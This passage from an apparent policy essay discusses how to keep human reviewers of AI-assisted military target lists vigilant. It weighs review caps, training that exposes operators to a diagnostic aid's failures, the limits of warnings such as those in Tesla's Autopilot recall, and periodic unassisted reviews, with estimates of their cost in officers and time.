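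The nearest military evidence comes from Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulator study, in which operators made most of their mistakes in the busier session. The study tested workload rather than a cap, and it had too few participants to show where a cap should be set. With a cap of 40 buildings per officer per day, reviewing a list of 1,000 in one day would take 25 officers. An army with only five could review 200 and would have to leave the other 800 alone. A commander in a hurry might object to the cap for this reason, but Shereshevsky and Shany might welcome it because it would limit strikes as well as errors.

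Limited evidence suggests that training works best when people experience the machine's failures. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Only some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely, and Bahner and colleagues concluded that such training reduces complacency but does not necessarily eliminate it. More thorough checking takes longer, so this training would achieve little in a unit that allows 20 seconds per case.

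Just telling people about a system's limits seems weaker. After investigations into crashes involving its Autopilot, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with more alerts and a written summary of the changes. Kahn and colleagues note that the update included no training or certification and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. The US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which an army can enforce far more easily than a car company can. The West Point experiment tested no training, so it cannot show which kind would work.

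Officers could also slow the loss of skill by reviewing one case in twenty from the raw evidence, without the software. These reviews would show how well they judge alone. If a full review takes ten minutes and an assisted one takes two, a hundred cases would take 240 minutes instead of 200, an increase of 20 per cent.
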